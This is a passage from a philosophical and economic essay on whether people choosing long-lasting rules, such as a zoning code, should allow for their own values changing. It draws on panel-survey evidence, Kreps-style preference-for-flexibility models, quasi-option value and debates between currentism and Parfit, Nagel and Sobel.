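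Kiley and Vaisey found no lasting change on about 40% of the questions. On most of the others, lasting change affected less than 1% of people, and it affected no more than 5% on any question. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley 2021) applied a different statistical method to the same questions, testing each group of respondents separately. Settled attitudes explained the answers better in 71% of the tests, lasting change explained them better in 16%, and the rest were unclear.

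Four years is short compared with the life of a zoning code. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used surveys from five countries, some of which had followed people for decades. It found lasting but small change on most of its 428 measures. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, puts Lersch's average at 0.07 of a standard deviation per decade. For height, a change of that size would be about half a centimetre.

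Across 609 questions from seven surveys, Edelmann and colleagues attributed about 9% of the lasting variation in answers to people changing during the survey, and the rest to differences that already existed between them. For abortion and civil liberties, the share due to change was close to zero. Their method cannot distinguish many people changing slightly from a few changing a great deal. Slight changes across a whole town would give Cordasco's argument little support, much less than if one resident in twenty came to want the opposite of what she voted for.

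Edelmann and colleagues found that passing fluctuations typically made up between a fifth and two-fifths of all the variation in answers. Some of this fluctuation is careless answering, but some must be people feeling differently from one year to the next. If a noisy building site has put Ana in a temper during the week of the vote, she has a reason to discount how she feels about flats just then, even if her underlying values never change. That is also a reason for abstraction, but it only supports discounting a mood, and it would favour a code that fits her settled view rather than one that keeps options open.

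### Basic values, moral convictions and tastes

These surveys mostly cover attitudes about politics and social life, but basic values, the broad priorities that Quoidbach and colleagues asked about, also seem fairly stable. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people for eight years, starting when they were 20 to 28. Rank-order stability, a correlation that equals 1 if everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else, averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four.

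Those are high figures for psychology, but they still allow for some change. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.77 means that about 22% of the people who care more than average about tradition, for example, will care less than average four years later. Some of this apparent change is measurement error, and most of the people who move from above average to below it will have started near the average. The correlation also doesn't capture changes that everyone makes equally. If the only change were that everyone came to care less about tradition by the same amount, the correlation would be 1.

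*The Structure of Value Change* reports four longitudinal studies in which conflicting values tended to move in opposite directions, so a person who comes to care more about novelty will probably care less about tradition. This makes a change of values more serious for someone living under a fixed rule, because she comes to want what the rule forbids while losing interest in what it protects.

Moral convictions are harder to isolate, because few surveys ask about them as such. The near-zero figures for abortion and civil liberties suggest that they are among the most settled things about an adult. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found that values with a moral side, such as materialism and unmitigated self-interest, were nearly as stable over three years as personality traits, although both of those declined on average. Gay rights were the main exception, with all six of Kiley and Vaisey's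 questions showing lasting change during years when Americans were constantly arguing about the subject. Opinion on marijuana also shifted over the same period, but mainly because younger people with different views were replacing older ones. Adults can evidently revise a moral view when the whole country is debating it, and a person choosing rules for thirty years cannot know which debates are coming.

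There is surprisingly little evidence about how tastes change. Quoidbach and colleagues relied on participants' memories, and Edelmann and colleagues warn that their panel surveys do not cover artistic taste. Ana's love of low roofs and big trees is closer to a taste than to a position on civil liberties, so we cannot use the panel surveys to determine how long it will last.

### Age, children and conversion

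Values are least settled in youth. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, rank-order stability over three years ranged from only 0.30 to 0.56, well below the figures for people in their twenties. On some of Kiley and Vaisey's questions, including whether other people can be trusted and whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, only people aged 30 or under showed evidence of lasting change. If Italians are similar, much of the rise in their support for euthanasia between 2006 and 2017 probably came from younger generations replacing older ones.

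The age pattern has exceptions. Older people changed their views more than younger people did on whether ageing parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that some questions do not become pressing until later in life, so young people have no clear view to keep. Housing may well be one of these questions, since Ana, at forty-five, may never have thought seriously about stairs.

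Surveys that compare age groups at a single moment cannot show how much people's values change or whether they foresee it. PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* reported that older people put more weight on stability and younger people on openness to change. That might be because people grow more cautious with age, or because the older generation was always more cautious.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that becoming a parent can change people in ways nobody can foresee, and Lersch notes growing evidence that attitudes shift after major transitions. But parents may differ from other people mainly because of who chooses to have children. Edelmann and colleagues think this kind of selection explains much of the difference between people in different social roles. Where researchers have estimated the effect of an experience, it tends to be modest. Edelmann and colleagues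 cite a study by Broćić and Miles of how higher education affects moral attitudes. The largest effect it found was on moral relativism, which graduate degrees in the humanities, arts and social sciences changed by about 0.2 of a standard deviation compared with having no degree.

Education may also make later change less likely. On more than 80% of the General Social Survey questions, change during the survey accounted for a smaller share of the lasting variation among college graduates than among non-graduates. Edelmann and colleagues do not claim that college causes this, since the two groups differ in many other ways.

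The importance people attach to religion changed less over the lifespan than any of the other 31 characteristics that Wright and colleagues tracked, but these are averages, in which conversions and losses of faith cancel out. Vaisey and Kiley found evidence of lasting individual change in half of their tests on religious activity, the highest share for any topic. A person who starts going to church makes friends there, and the friends help to keep her going. These findings don't include a conversion rate, so Ana's one in ten chance of leaving her church remains a guess.

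### How likely does a change have to be?

Cordasco's argument can work even if people's values rarely change, as long as the chance of a lasting change while the rules are in force is high enough to act on. How high it must be depends on how much people would lose if their values changed.

Small rates of change add up over the life of a constitution or a zoning code. Suppose that 1% of adults make a lasting change on some question every two years, and that it is a different 1% each time. After twenty years, a tenth of them will have changed. The figure would be far lower on the many questions where the surveys detect no lasting change. But if Ana has ten convictions, each with an independent one in ten chance of changing in twenty years, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will change. (The chance is lower if people who change one conviction tend to be the same people who change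 others.) She can be right to expect each conviction to last and also to expect at least one to change, much as Ellenberg said about tastes. So the evidence gives her a better reason to want rules that can be revised in general than to give way on any particular point.

For many people on many questions, the argument has little force. A sixty-year-old graduate who has held the same view of abortion since her twenties can reasonably expect to keep it, so she would need some reason other than the chance that her view will change to discount it when choosing rules. The argument has more force for people under thirty, and for anyone choosing rules on a matter she has not yet had to live with or one the public is only beginning to debate. It also applies to people whose values are very likely to stay the same but who would lose a great deal if they changed.

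If people underestimate how much they will change, a rational chooser should correct for it. She should start from how often people like her change their minds on that kind of question, then adjust for what she knows about herself, such as whether she has already kept the conviction through a divorce or a move abroad. If Ana is certain that she will always feel as she does about flats, the evidence on how well people predict their own values is a reason to be less certain, especially about whether the low roofs will go on mattering to her. It doesn't justify assuming that her values are as likely to change as not. Even after the correction, the chance that she will change her view of civil liberties may be close to zero.

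Unlike a veil of ignorance, this correction adds to what Ana knows. She has to accept a fact about people like her, just as a driver might have to accept that many drivers overrate their skill. But Cordasco wanted to appeal to doubts that people actually have, and someone who feels no doubt must first be persuaded to doubt.

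## When is it worth paying to keep options open?

Even if Ana accepts that she may change her mind about flats, she may decide that preparing for it isn't worthwhile. People who know their houses could burn down still turn down insurance if it is too expensive. Cordasco's third premise is that people give up less by keeping their options open than the expected lock-in loss. This will be true of only some people and some rules. Economists have worked out fairly exactly what it depends on, though mostly for decisions about dinners, factories and forests.

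### Choosing a menu before choosing from it

Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, made an early attempt to model this kind of caution mathematically. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he described his aim as expressing a present preference for flexibility in future preferences. He had in mind a planner who does not yet know what a country will want to produce. The planner may prefer machinery that can make many things, even though specialised machinery would be cheaper if he knew what would be needed.

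*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps 1979) gives the standard model of this idea. A person first chooses a menu and later picks one thing from it. *A* ≽ *B* means that she likes menu *A* at least as much as menu *B*, *A* ~ *B* means that she is indifferent between them, and *A* ∪ *B* is the menu that combines the two. Kreps imposed three conditions on how she ranks menus.

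1. She can compare any two menus, and her comparisons are consistent. If *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, then *A* ≽ *C*.
2. Extra options never make a menu worse. If *A* contains everything in *B*, then *A* ≽ *B*.
3. If adding *B* to *A* is worth nothing to her, adding *B* is still worth nothing when the menu also contains other things. If *A* ~ *A* ∪ *B*, then *A* ∪ *C* ~ *A* ∪ *B* ∪ *C* for every menu *C*.

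The third condition is the least obvious. Suppose Ana sees no use in adding bungalows to a list of homes that includes cottages, because she cannot imagine a mood in which she would prefer a bungalow. Then she should see no use in adding bungalows to a list of cottages and flats either.

Kreps proved that, when the number of options is finite, anyone whose rankings meet these conditions chooses as if she gave each menu the value

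*V*(*A*) = Σₛ max { *U*(*x*, *s*) : *x* in *A* }

Each *s* is a possible future state of her tastes, and *U*(*x*, *s*) is how much option *x* is worth to her in that state. To value a menu, she finds the best option on it for each state and adds up the values of those options.

Suppose Ana imagines two futures. In one she still loves the old street, so *U* is 8 for keeping the street and 0 for flats. In the other she wants a flat, so *U* is 0 for the street and 3 for flats. A code that permits only the old street is worth 8 + 0 = 8, and a code that permits either is worth 8 + 3 = 11. Both codes permit her present favourite, so the extra 3 comes entirely from the future in which she prefers flats.

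If Ana knew exactly what she would want later, a menu of two options would be worth only as much to her as the better option alone. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini explain in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* that this is why a desire for flexibility reveals that a person is uncertain about her later preferences.

Kreps's second condition assumes that people give up nothing to keep extra options, so his theorem cannot establish Cordasco's premise. The theorem explains why an extra option may have value, but Ana still has to compare that value with what she would give up to keep the option.

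### What choices between menus do not reveal

In Ana's example, flats add 3 to the value of the longer menu. That could be a one in five chance of gaining 15 or a one in ten chance of gaining 30. Ana would make the same choices between menus in either case, so nobody could tell from them whether she thinks a change is likely, or unlikely but important.

This matters to anyone who wants to correct Ana's judgment, but not to Ana when she votes, because she then needs only the product of the chance and the gain. If psychologists are right that people underestimate how much they will change, Ana should raise her estimate of the chance and keep her estimate of the gain the same, but she can't do that if she has only an overall feeling that flexibility is worth a little. One remedy, from Sadowski, is to let choices between menus depend on events that anyone can observe. Ana might be asked which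 code she would want if her children stayed in town and which if they moved abroad. Sadowski shows that such choices can separate her beliefs from her tastes, provided the events make enough difference to what she chooses.

Kreps's theorem does not determine which futures a person has in mind. Suppose the possible homes are a cottage, a terraced house and a flat, and Ana prefers a longer menu of homes to a shorter one. She may imagine three futures, each with a different favourite, and be indifferent between the other two homes in each. Or she may imagine three futures with different favourites in which she ranks all the homes. Both fit her choices. Dekel and his co-authors tell such cases apart by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu has two options, the cottage and a coin toss between the terraced house and the flat, and a coin toss between the cottage and the terraced house is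 added. The addition is useless to Ana if she is always indifferent between the two homes that are not her favourite, but useful if in some future she puts the terraced house first, the cottage second and the flat last.

A person may also want a long menu without expecting her tastes to change. Barberà and Grodal, in *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice*, obtain essentially Kreps's result for someone whose tastes are fixed but who is unsure which options will still exist when she chooses. Ana's only reason for wanting the code to allow flats might be that she fears the cottages will all be sold by the time she moves. So even a unanimous vote for a flexible code would not prove that the residents doubted their own values.

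### A model with two options

Cordasco's 2026 article puts a price on flexibility. His example is a restaurant booking for people who may want meat or fish tomorrow, but the model fits the zoning code. Let *m* be keeping the street as it is and *f* allowing flats. Let *p* be the chance that Ana will prefer *f* when it matters, and *v* what she gets if she then has whatever she prefers. If the rules hold her to *m* when she wants *f*, she loses *γ*. If they hold her to *f* when she wants *m*, she loses *δ*. Keeping both open costs her *k*, whether or not she changes. The expected values are:

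- locking in *m*: (1 − *p*)*v* + *p*(*v* − *γ*) = *v* − *pγ*
- locking in *f*: *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*v* − *δ*) = *v* − (1 − *p*)*δ*
- keeping both open: *v* − *k*

Keeping both open is therefore best when *k* is less than both *pγ* and (1 − *p*)*δ*. This condition would be the same if *v*, the value of satisfied preferences, differed between the two futures, because the difference would appear in all three lines and cancel out.

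Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she will come to value building, and estimates her lock-in loss at 50. The alternative to a permanent ban is a staged rule, under which the town permits a few blocks at a time and the permission lapses unless the town renews it. Ana estimates that this rule would make her worse off by 6, because she would have to look at the blocks and attend hearings. Her expected lock-in loss under a ban is 0.2 × 50 = 10, which is more than 6, so she accepts the staged rule. The table also assumes that *v* is 100 and *δ* is 50.

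| | Ana still loves the old street | Ana has come to want flats | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Staged rule | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Unrestricted building | 50 | 100 | 60 |

Cordasco writes that the menu "strictly dominates" a single option when these conditions hold. In decision theory, that usually means one choice is better whatever happens, which is not true here. There is a four-in-five chance that Ana will keep her present tastes and will have given up 6 for no benefit, like someone who insures a house that never burns down.

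She would refuse the staged rule if her chance of changing were below 6/50, or 0.12, or if it were above 0.88, because she would then do better to let the builders proceed. As the cost rises, these limits converge, meeting at 0.5 when the cost reaches 25. Above that cost, she would refuse the staged rule whatever her chance of changing. In general, some level of uncertainty justifies the cost only if *k* is less than *γδ*/(*γ* + *δ*).

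Ana's decision is fairly sensitive to her guesses. If her chance of changing over twenty years were only 0.1, she should vote for the ban. She should also vote for it if the chance is still 0.2 but she discounts later losses at 3% a year. A loss of 50 in twenty years then counts as about 28 today, and the expected loss falls to about 5.5. She might still vote against the ban if she is cautious, because the calculation gives no extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome.

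The two figures Ana compares also belong to different times. She will bear much of the 6 while she still has her present tastes, but she will feel the 50 only after they have changed. Witsenhausen (1974), in *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, describes this difficulty for a committee that plans over many years while its opinions shift. The zero point and scale of each year's utilities are arbitrary, so a total across years is arbitrary too. At forty-five, Ana must decide for herself how much weight to give her frustration at sixty-five, which assumes that it counts for her now at all.

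### Decisions that cannot be undone

Ana's calculation treats the choice as a one-time decision. Often she can wait, and waiting has a value of its own if she will learn something in the meantime and cannot reverse what she does today. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974, as did Claude Henry. Economists call the value of waiting quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older kind of option value that depends on people's dislike of risk.

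The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the value of keeping options open with the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. Similarly, Ana's town can keep a wood or clear it for houses. Nobody knows yet how much people will value the wood, but a high and a low value are equally likely. Keeping it for good is worth 320 if the value proves high and 60 if low, an average of 190. Clearing it now is worth 200. If the town had to decide permanently today, it should clear the wood.

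But the town can keep the wood for now and decide once it knows the wood's value. If the value is high, it keeps the wood and gets 320. If the value is low, it clears the wood and gets 140, which is less than the 200 from clearing today because the houses come later. The average is 230, so waiting is 30 better than clearing today, although clearing was the better choice when waiting was impossible.

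Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the value of learning as the difference between two quantities:

E[max(*K*, *C*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*C*])

*K* and *C* are what the town gets in the later period from keeping the wood and from clearing it, and E stands for the expected value. On the left, the town learns both values before choosing the better course, while on the right it chooses the course with the higher expected value without learning them. With the wood still standing, the town gets 230 if it learns before choosing and 190 if it does not, so learning is worth 40. The difference is never negative, because a town that learns more can still do what it would have done otherwise. It also does not depend on the town disliking risk.

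However, the OECD points out that there is nothing to gain from delay if nobody will know more at the end of it. Ana only has to grow older to find out whether she still cares about rooflines, but she may not find out whether she could live happily beside a block of flats unless somebody builds one.

For Ana's street, quasi-option value at first supports the ban, because the town can replace its old houses later but cannot get them back once it has pulled them down. Arrow, Fisher and Henry were explaining why it can make sense to postpone development, which is what Ana wanted before she doubted her values. The ban threatens to lock her in because it is hard to repeal. A ban that lapsed after ten years unless the town renewed it would keep open many of the same options as a staged building rule, and would also keep the houses. Under Cordasco's own staged scheme, the town can withdraw permission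 to build more but, as he accepts, cannot undo a building.

Waiting can also cause losses that nobody can reverse. Ben will not get back ten years of high rent, or the children he and his partner put off having because they had no room. The OECD makes the same point about climate change, where governments may waste money they cannot recover by acting early, or allow irreversible warming by acting late. Since either course can cause irreversible losses, the town has to compare how large and how likely those losses are, rather than simply choose the course that keeps more options open.

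There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, however, the value people placed on waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement. We can't infer much about a street from either result, and both concern uncertainty about what a natural resource is worth rather than a deliberate allowance for changing values.

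### Do people pay for flexibility?

Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested whether people will give up money to keep options open. They recruited 239 workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. A Low contract paid 20 cents for 20 correct sums, and a High contract paid 40 cents for 50. A Flex contract let the worker stop at either point. Everyone worked under all three contracts and then chose among them for a final session. Dean and McNeill attached small payments to the choices to see who would give up at least a cent for one contract over another.

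Dean and McNeill excluded nearly half of the workers because their answers suggested inattention. Some had turned down 50 cents, more than any of the contracts could earn them. Of the remaining 124, 35% gave up money to have Flex rather than Low and also to have Flex rather than High. Random answers would have produced at most about 17%. The share rose to 48% when they counted everyone who paid for flexibility in any version of the question, including versions with a low target of 5, 10 or 15 sums. Only 6% paid to have fewer options. The exclusions did not create the result, because 43% of the full group had paid for Flex in the main version.

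Workers who were willing to pay for an option were more likely to have used it before. Among those willing to pay to have the low target added to the High contract, 37% had stopped at 20 sums in their earlier Flex session, compared with 9% of the others. Few workers seem to have wanted Flex because they feared running out of time, since only 17% of those too slow to finish 50 sums would pay for it, compared with 39% of the others.

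In a second experiment, with 149 workers, Dean and McNeill varied the uncertainty themselves. The high target was 30 sums, 70 sums, or one of the two picked at random after the worker had chosen a contract. Of the 61 workers who passed the attention checks, 41% paid for flexibility when the target was random. When they knew the target, 23% did so if it was 30 sums and 16% if it was 70.

This is good evidence that uncertainty makes some people pay for flexibility, but weaker evidence about changing values. In the second experiment, the workers were uncertain about a fact, namely how hard the job would be. Dean and McNeill think the workers in the first experiment were unsure how they would weigh effort against money when the time came. That is uncertainty about a preference, but one that changes with tiredness over an hour, not with age over twenty years. The sums were also tiny, since workers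 would pay only about 4 cents on average to add the low target.

Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, reports an online field experiment on real decisions about disclosing personal data. In individual choices, people preferred flexibility to committing themselves in advance. Cofone attributes their behaviour to uncertainty about what companies will do with the data. However, just over half of the attentive workers in Dean and McNeill's first experiment did not pay for flexibility in any version of the question, and Ana's neighbours may not either.

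### When fewer options are better

Kreps's second condition, that extra options never make a menu worse, does not hold for many real choices. Dekel and his colleagues mention complexity, strategy and temptation as reasons to want a shorter menu. Even when no option tempts people into choices they will regret, an open rule can leave Ana worse off than she expects in several ways.

Keeping options open takes money and attention. Under the staged rule, the town has to measure rents, hold reviews and pay lawyers, and Ana has to give up evenings to read reports. She may be glad to do this for one rule, but she would soon run out of evenings if the town also reviewed its school catchments, parking and pub hours every five years. Each further option also adds less than the one before. Once there is a satisfactory option for every future Ana thinks possible, adding more only increases her reading.

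An extra option can also harm people who turn it down, if they later have to answer for that choice to others or to themselves. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, give the example of a doctor choosing between an established and a standard treatment, who could also make an experimental one available. Adding the experimental treatment raises the expected benefit from 6 to 6.5. But because it sometimes turns out to have been by far the best treatment, adding it also widens the average gap between what the doctor achieves and what she could have achieved with perfect knowledge, from 2 to 3.5. Let *K* measure how much each unit of that gap hurts her. The choice is worth 6 − 2*K* to her without the experimental treatment and 6.5 − 3.5*K* with it, so she prefers not to have it available whenever *K* is above 1/3. A town councillor who expects voters to blame her for every block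 she allows or refuses might similarly prefer a code that leaves her no discretion.

Keeping options open can also prevent goods that exist only when people have closed off the alternatives. Ana's neighbour might spend her savings on restoring a slate roof if she knew that the street would stay as it is, but not if the town could permit a six-storey block next door in five years. Under the staged rule she leaves the roof unrepaired, and Ana never gets to see it restored, even if nobody ever applies to build. Promises work in a similar way. A couple who agree to review their marriage every five years keep their options open, but they give up a lifelong commitment to do so. Each may then hesitate to leave a job for the other, and they would lose the life they could have built on that sacrifice.

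Kreps's formula gives an option the same value on every menu. One could restore this by counting "an old street that everyone expects to last" as a separate option. But the staged rule lacks that option, so its menu is no longer just the ban's menu with more options added, and Ana has to include the loss in *k*. If the unrepaired roofs and the neighbours' reluctance to invest add 5 to *k*, it rises to 11, which is more than the expected lock-in loss of 10, and she should reject the staged rule.

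The town may be able to recover part of this loss by choosing a longer term. Twenty-five years of protection might be enough to make a roof worth repairing, and the protection would still end. Marriage vows are harder to limit to a fixed term, because the couple value them partly for having no end date.

### Choosing without probabilities

Ana's 0.2 is a guess, and for some changes she could not even guess. Residents who wrote rules to protect old roofs in the 1970s could hardly have estimated the probability that they would come to want solar panels. Cordasco argues that the case for flexibility holds even when people can't estimate such probabilities. A town can limit its losses from a trial by keeping it small and setting an end date, but the loss from shutting out something that people later come to value may be large and hard to foresee.

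Ana can work backwards from the result that the staged rule is worth having if her chance of changing is above 0.12. She then needs to judge only whether her chance is above or below that figure. If she thinks it is between 0.15 and 0.4, she can accept the rule without a more precise estimate. If she thinks it could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.4, she can't decide from this calculation alone.

Ana might instead ignore probabilities and follow maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes. In the table, the staged rule gives her 94 at worst and the other two give her 50. She would reach the same answer by comparing how far each rule could fall short of the best she might have had, which is 6 for the staged rule and 50 for the others. But both methods would still favour the staged rule if it cost 49 and she had only a one-in-a-million chance of changing her mind. To avoid paying for protection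 against every conceivable change of heart, she has to judge at least that the chance of one is not negligible, which is already a rough estimate of probability.

Cordasco's argument also depends on the trial being as limited as he supposes. If the builder has to fell a row of hundred-year-old trees for the first block, the town cannot get them back when the trial ends. The case for acting without probabilities is good when the town would lose little by the trial and can really withdraw from it. But if both mistakes would be permanent, the case is weak, because Ana has no reason to fear one more than the other until she has some idea how likely each is.

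Kreps later reinterpreted his theorem as a description of people who cannot list everything that might happen. Such a person can still rank menus consistently, and will then behave as if she had a list of her possible future preferences. Dekel and his colleagues leave open whether she actually foresees them. Kreps's reinterpretation helps explain why people value flexibility without knowing what they will use it for. The theorem does not help Ana decide, because it applies to someone who has already ranked the menus.

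According to Witsenhausen, planners with no forecast of their own opinions most likely treat their present ones as permanent, and revise their plans whenever this turns out to be wrong. This approach, which he called assumed permanence, is convenient but can lead to early commitments that are expensive to reverse. American energy policy looked different in 1973 than in 1953, largely because people had come to care more about the environment. Nobody in 1953 could have predicted how far that change would go, but Witsenhausen thought a planner should have allowed for the possibility, and even a rough model of how opinions change would be an improvement. Ana could start building such a model by asking people who moved to the street twenty years ago what they thought about flats then.

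## Why should values I do not yet hold count now?

Ana accepted the staged building rule because a 0.2 chance of losing 50 under a permanent ban outweighed a loss of 6. In that calculation, she gave a disappointment at sixty-five the same weight as one today. Cordasco's second premise, that what a person will value later counts for her now, allows this. But she doesn't want flats now, and it isn't obvious why a wish she may have in twenty years should affect her vote.

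It helps to put the question as a number. Let *w* be the weight Ana gives to a loss by the values she may hold later, compared with an equal loss by the values she holds now. At *w* = 1 she counts the two equally, and at *w* = 0 she ignores the later one. If the whole cost of 6 falls on her present values, she prefers the staged rule to the ban only when

*w* × 0.2 × 50 > 6

so *w* must be above 0.6. The weight is just a device for comparing philosophers who state their views in very different terms. It is separate from the chance that Ana will change, which the 0.2 already covers. She could be certain that she will want flats and still give that no weight.

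| *w* | Expected lock-in loss, as Ana counts it now | Chance of changing above which the staged rule beats the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 0.12 or less | 1.2 or less | None: the ban is at least as good even if she is sure to change |

The 3% discount rate that tipped Ana towards the ban amounts, over twenty years, to a *w* of about 0.55.

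### The case for counting only the present

Currentism is the view that only a person's present desires give her basic reasons, meaning reasons that do not depend on serving some further end. In *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*, Shemmer (2020) counts J. L. Mackie, Bernard Williams, Harry Frankfurt, Mark Schroeder and Sharon Street among its defenders, but acknowledges that many of them never discuss the issue explicitly.

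A currentist can grant that Ana will be the same person at sixty-five, that she may want flats badly then, and that she will have good reason to be angry about the code. None of this gives her a reason at forty-five unless she cares about it at forty-five. If she lacks a desire now and doesn't mind that it will be frustrated later, its frustration is no loss to her now. This is awkward for Cordasco, who presents his argument as instrumental, because flats are not yet among Ana's ends.

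An argument from Williams supports counting only present values. As Sobel (2011) explains in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Williams held that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it, at least once she has deliberated soundly. On this view, reasons must be able to explain what people do, and a desire that Ana acquires at sixty-five cannot explain how she voted at forty-five.

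Currentists can also appeal to past desires. Derek Parfit wanted to be a poet when he was young, and asked whether this gave him any reason to write poems after he had lost the desire. Most people would say no. If past desires give us no reasons now, a currentist can ask why future ones should.

The hardest case for currentism is future agony. Shemmer imagines a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope. He knows he could be left disabled and in pain for life, and he truly doesn't care. Parfit argued that such a person still has a reason to avoid the agony, and that theories which base reasons on present desires must therefore be false. Street replies that nearly everyone does care about their future pain, so people wrongly generalise from their own case. She thinks that if we managed to imagine a consistent person who truly did not care, we would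 stop believing that he had a reason to avoid the agony.

It is hard to know whether she is right, because such a person is hard to imagine. But even someone who agrees with Parfit about agony need not accept all of Cordasco's premise. Part of Ana's possible loss is physical. She might be climbing stairs on painful knees because nobody could build a block with a lift. The rest might be frustration that her town no longer looks or works as she thinks it should. Parfit's example is a persuasive reason to count the pain now, but it has little bearing on the frustration.

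### Reasons that do not depend on time

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel took the opposite view to the currentists. By his argument, if present desires were the only source of reasons, Ana could have reason to work for a ban that she knows she will later have reason to undo, and no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want. Nagel found this absurd and thought it treated a person's future self as less real than her present one. MacIntosh sets out Nagel's argument to reject it in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (2001).

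He argues instead that reasons are timeless. If it would be good for something to happen in twenty years, that is a reason to help bring it about now, whatever one wants. Desires matter only when they affect what would be good. If flats would be good for Ana at sixty-five, she cannot discount them merely because that is a long way off, so *w* is 1.

Nagel's reasons are also impersonal, which is a problem for Cordasco. If a good outcome gives Ana a reason regardless of when it happens, it also gives her one regardless of whom it happens to, so Ben's need for a home counts as well. This may be correct, but Cordasco's argument was not supposed to depend on that moral demand.

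MacIntosh denies that the present-desire theory leads to absurdity. He considers a person whose values will inevitably change as he matures, so that his later aims are incompatible with his present ones. On this theory, it is rational for him to pursue each aim while he has it. That would be absurd only if he had to pursue incompatible aims at once, which the theory never requires. Still, someone who spends a year building a wall and the next year knocking it down has wasted two years. MacIntosh answers that if the builder foresees the demolition, he should expect less from building the wall, so he may already have reason to do something else.

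MacIntosh also argues that reasons cannot always be timeless. He borrows a case from Gregory Kavka in which a leader can deter a nuclear attack only by coming to want to retaliate, although retaliation would kill millions for no benefit. If a theory holds that people should do whatever brings about good outcomes, it implies that the leader should form this desire. If it also holds that it is rational to desire only good outcomes, it implies that the leader should not. MacIntosh concludes that what is rational to want must change with circumstances, though he acknowledges that most philosophers would instead say that the leader has a good reason to become irrational. Ana, however, can protect the street without coming to want flats, so even if the argument works against Nagel, it doesn't show that she may ignore her later wishes.

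### Why count one's own future but not other people?

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contrasts two theories of rationality. On the Self-interest theory, a person has most reason to do what would be best for her over her whole life, and later parts of her life matter no less because they come later. On the Present-aim theory, she has most reason to do what would best achieve her present aims. Cordasco's argument is close to the Self-interest theory, because it implies that Ana should care about times other than the present but not that she should care about other people.

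Parfit thought the Self-interest theory was vulnerable from two sides. If a moralist asked Ana why Ben's rent doesn't count, she might answer that Ben is somebody else. A Present-aim theorist could then say that her later wish for flats doesn't count either, because it belongs to some other time. Nagel treats every person and every time alike, whereas the Present-aim theory gives special importance to both "I" and "now". A Self-interest theorist gives special importance only to "I", and has to explain why "now" should be treated differently.

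Sobel's explanation is that people last through time. Ana is the same person at forty-five and sixty-five, so what she cares about at sixty-five is her own concern, while Ben's rent never is. If she existed only for a moment, she would have only that moment's concerns. Sobel therefore sees no reason to start with the present self and demand an argument for why it should care about the rest of the person's life.

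Sobel proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle. If a person will have a reason to get something later, she has a reason now to make getting it easier. Unlike Nagel, Sobel thinks that reasons come from what people happen to care about. His principle applies whatever Ana is going to want, even if it is a casino. He compares it to the rule that anyone who has an end has a reason to take the means to it, which also applies to everyone and adds no new ends. He replies to Williams that a reason only has to be able to move someone who deliberates soundly. If sound deliberation includes caring about what one will later care about, then reasons based on Ana's later desires meet this condition.

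Shemmer objects that this defence is circular. Sobel says people who follow the principle serve their own concerns, but the dispute is about whether a person's later concerns are among those she should serve now. The fact that they belong to the same person doesn't settle this. Ana's sixty-fifth birthday will be hers, but that gives her no reason to celebrate it at forty-five. Shemmer also describes a man with intellectual interests who will one day lose them and care only about getting rich. The question is whether he must start saving for that life now, when he sees nothing wrong with it but doesn't find it appealing.

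Shemmer says that the charge of circularity does not refute the principle. A currentist who assumed that only present concerns matter would also be arguing in a circle. The objection therefore favors neither side, and which one seems to need further argument depends largely on which view one starts from.

A more practical limitation of the transfer principle is that it implies *w* is above zero but doesn't determine how far above. Shemmer asks whether agony in sixty years should count as much as agony next year, and why giving future reasons half the weight of present ones should be more rational than giving them two-thirds. He thinks nobody gives them equal weight, though doing so might look less arbitrary. Some of the difference in weight comes from uncertainty about the future, but people also differ in how much they care about the future, and he doesn't think this makes almost all of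 them irrational.

Sobel calls the principle an "unhappily vague placeholder" for a more detailed one. He also admits that he doesn't know how it applies to someone who may or may not develop a desire to paint, which is Ana's situation. The obvious extension is to multiply by the chance that the desire will arise, as she did. But if Ana accepts the principle, multiplies by 0.2 and settles on a *w* of 0.3, she gives her later values some weight, as Sobel requires, and still votes for the ban.

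### Judging a life as a whole

One could try to settle how much future values should count by deciding what makes a whole life go well. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) defines a prudent person as one who acts to satisfy the preferences of her entire life as fully as possible. At each moment a person ranks the courses her life could take, with some preferences stronger than others. Bricker averages these rankings over her lifetime, so a preference counts for more the stronger it is and the longer she has it.

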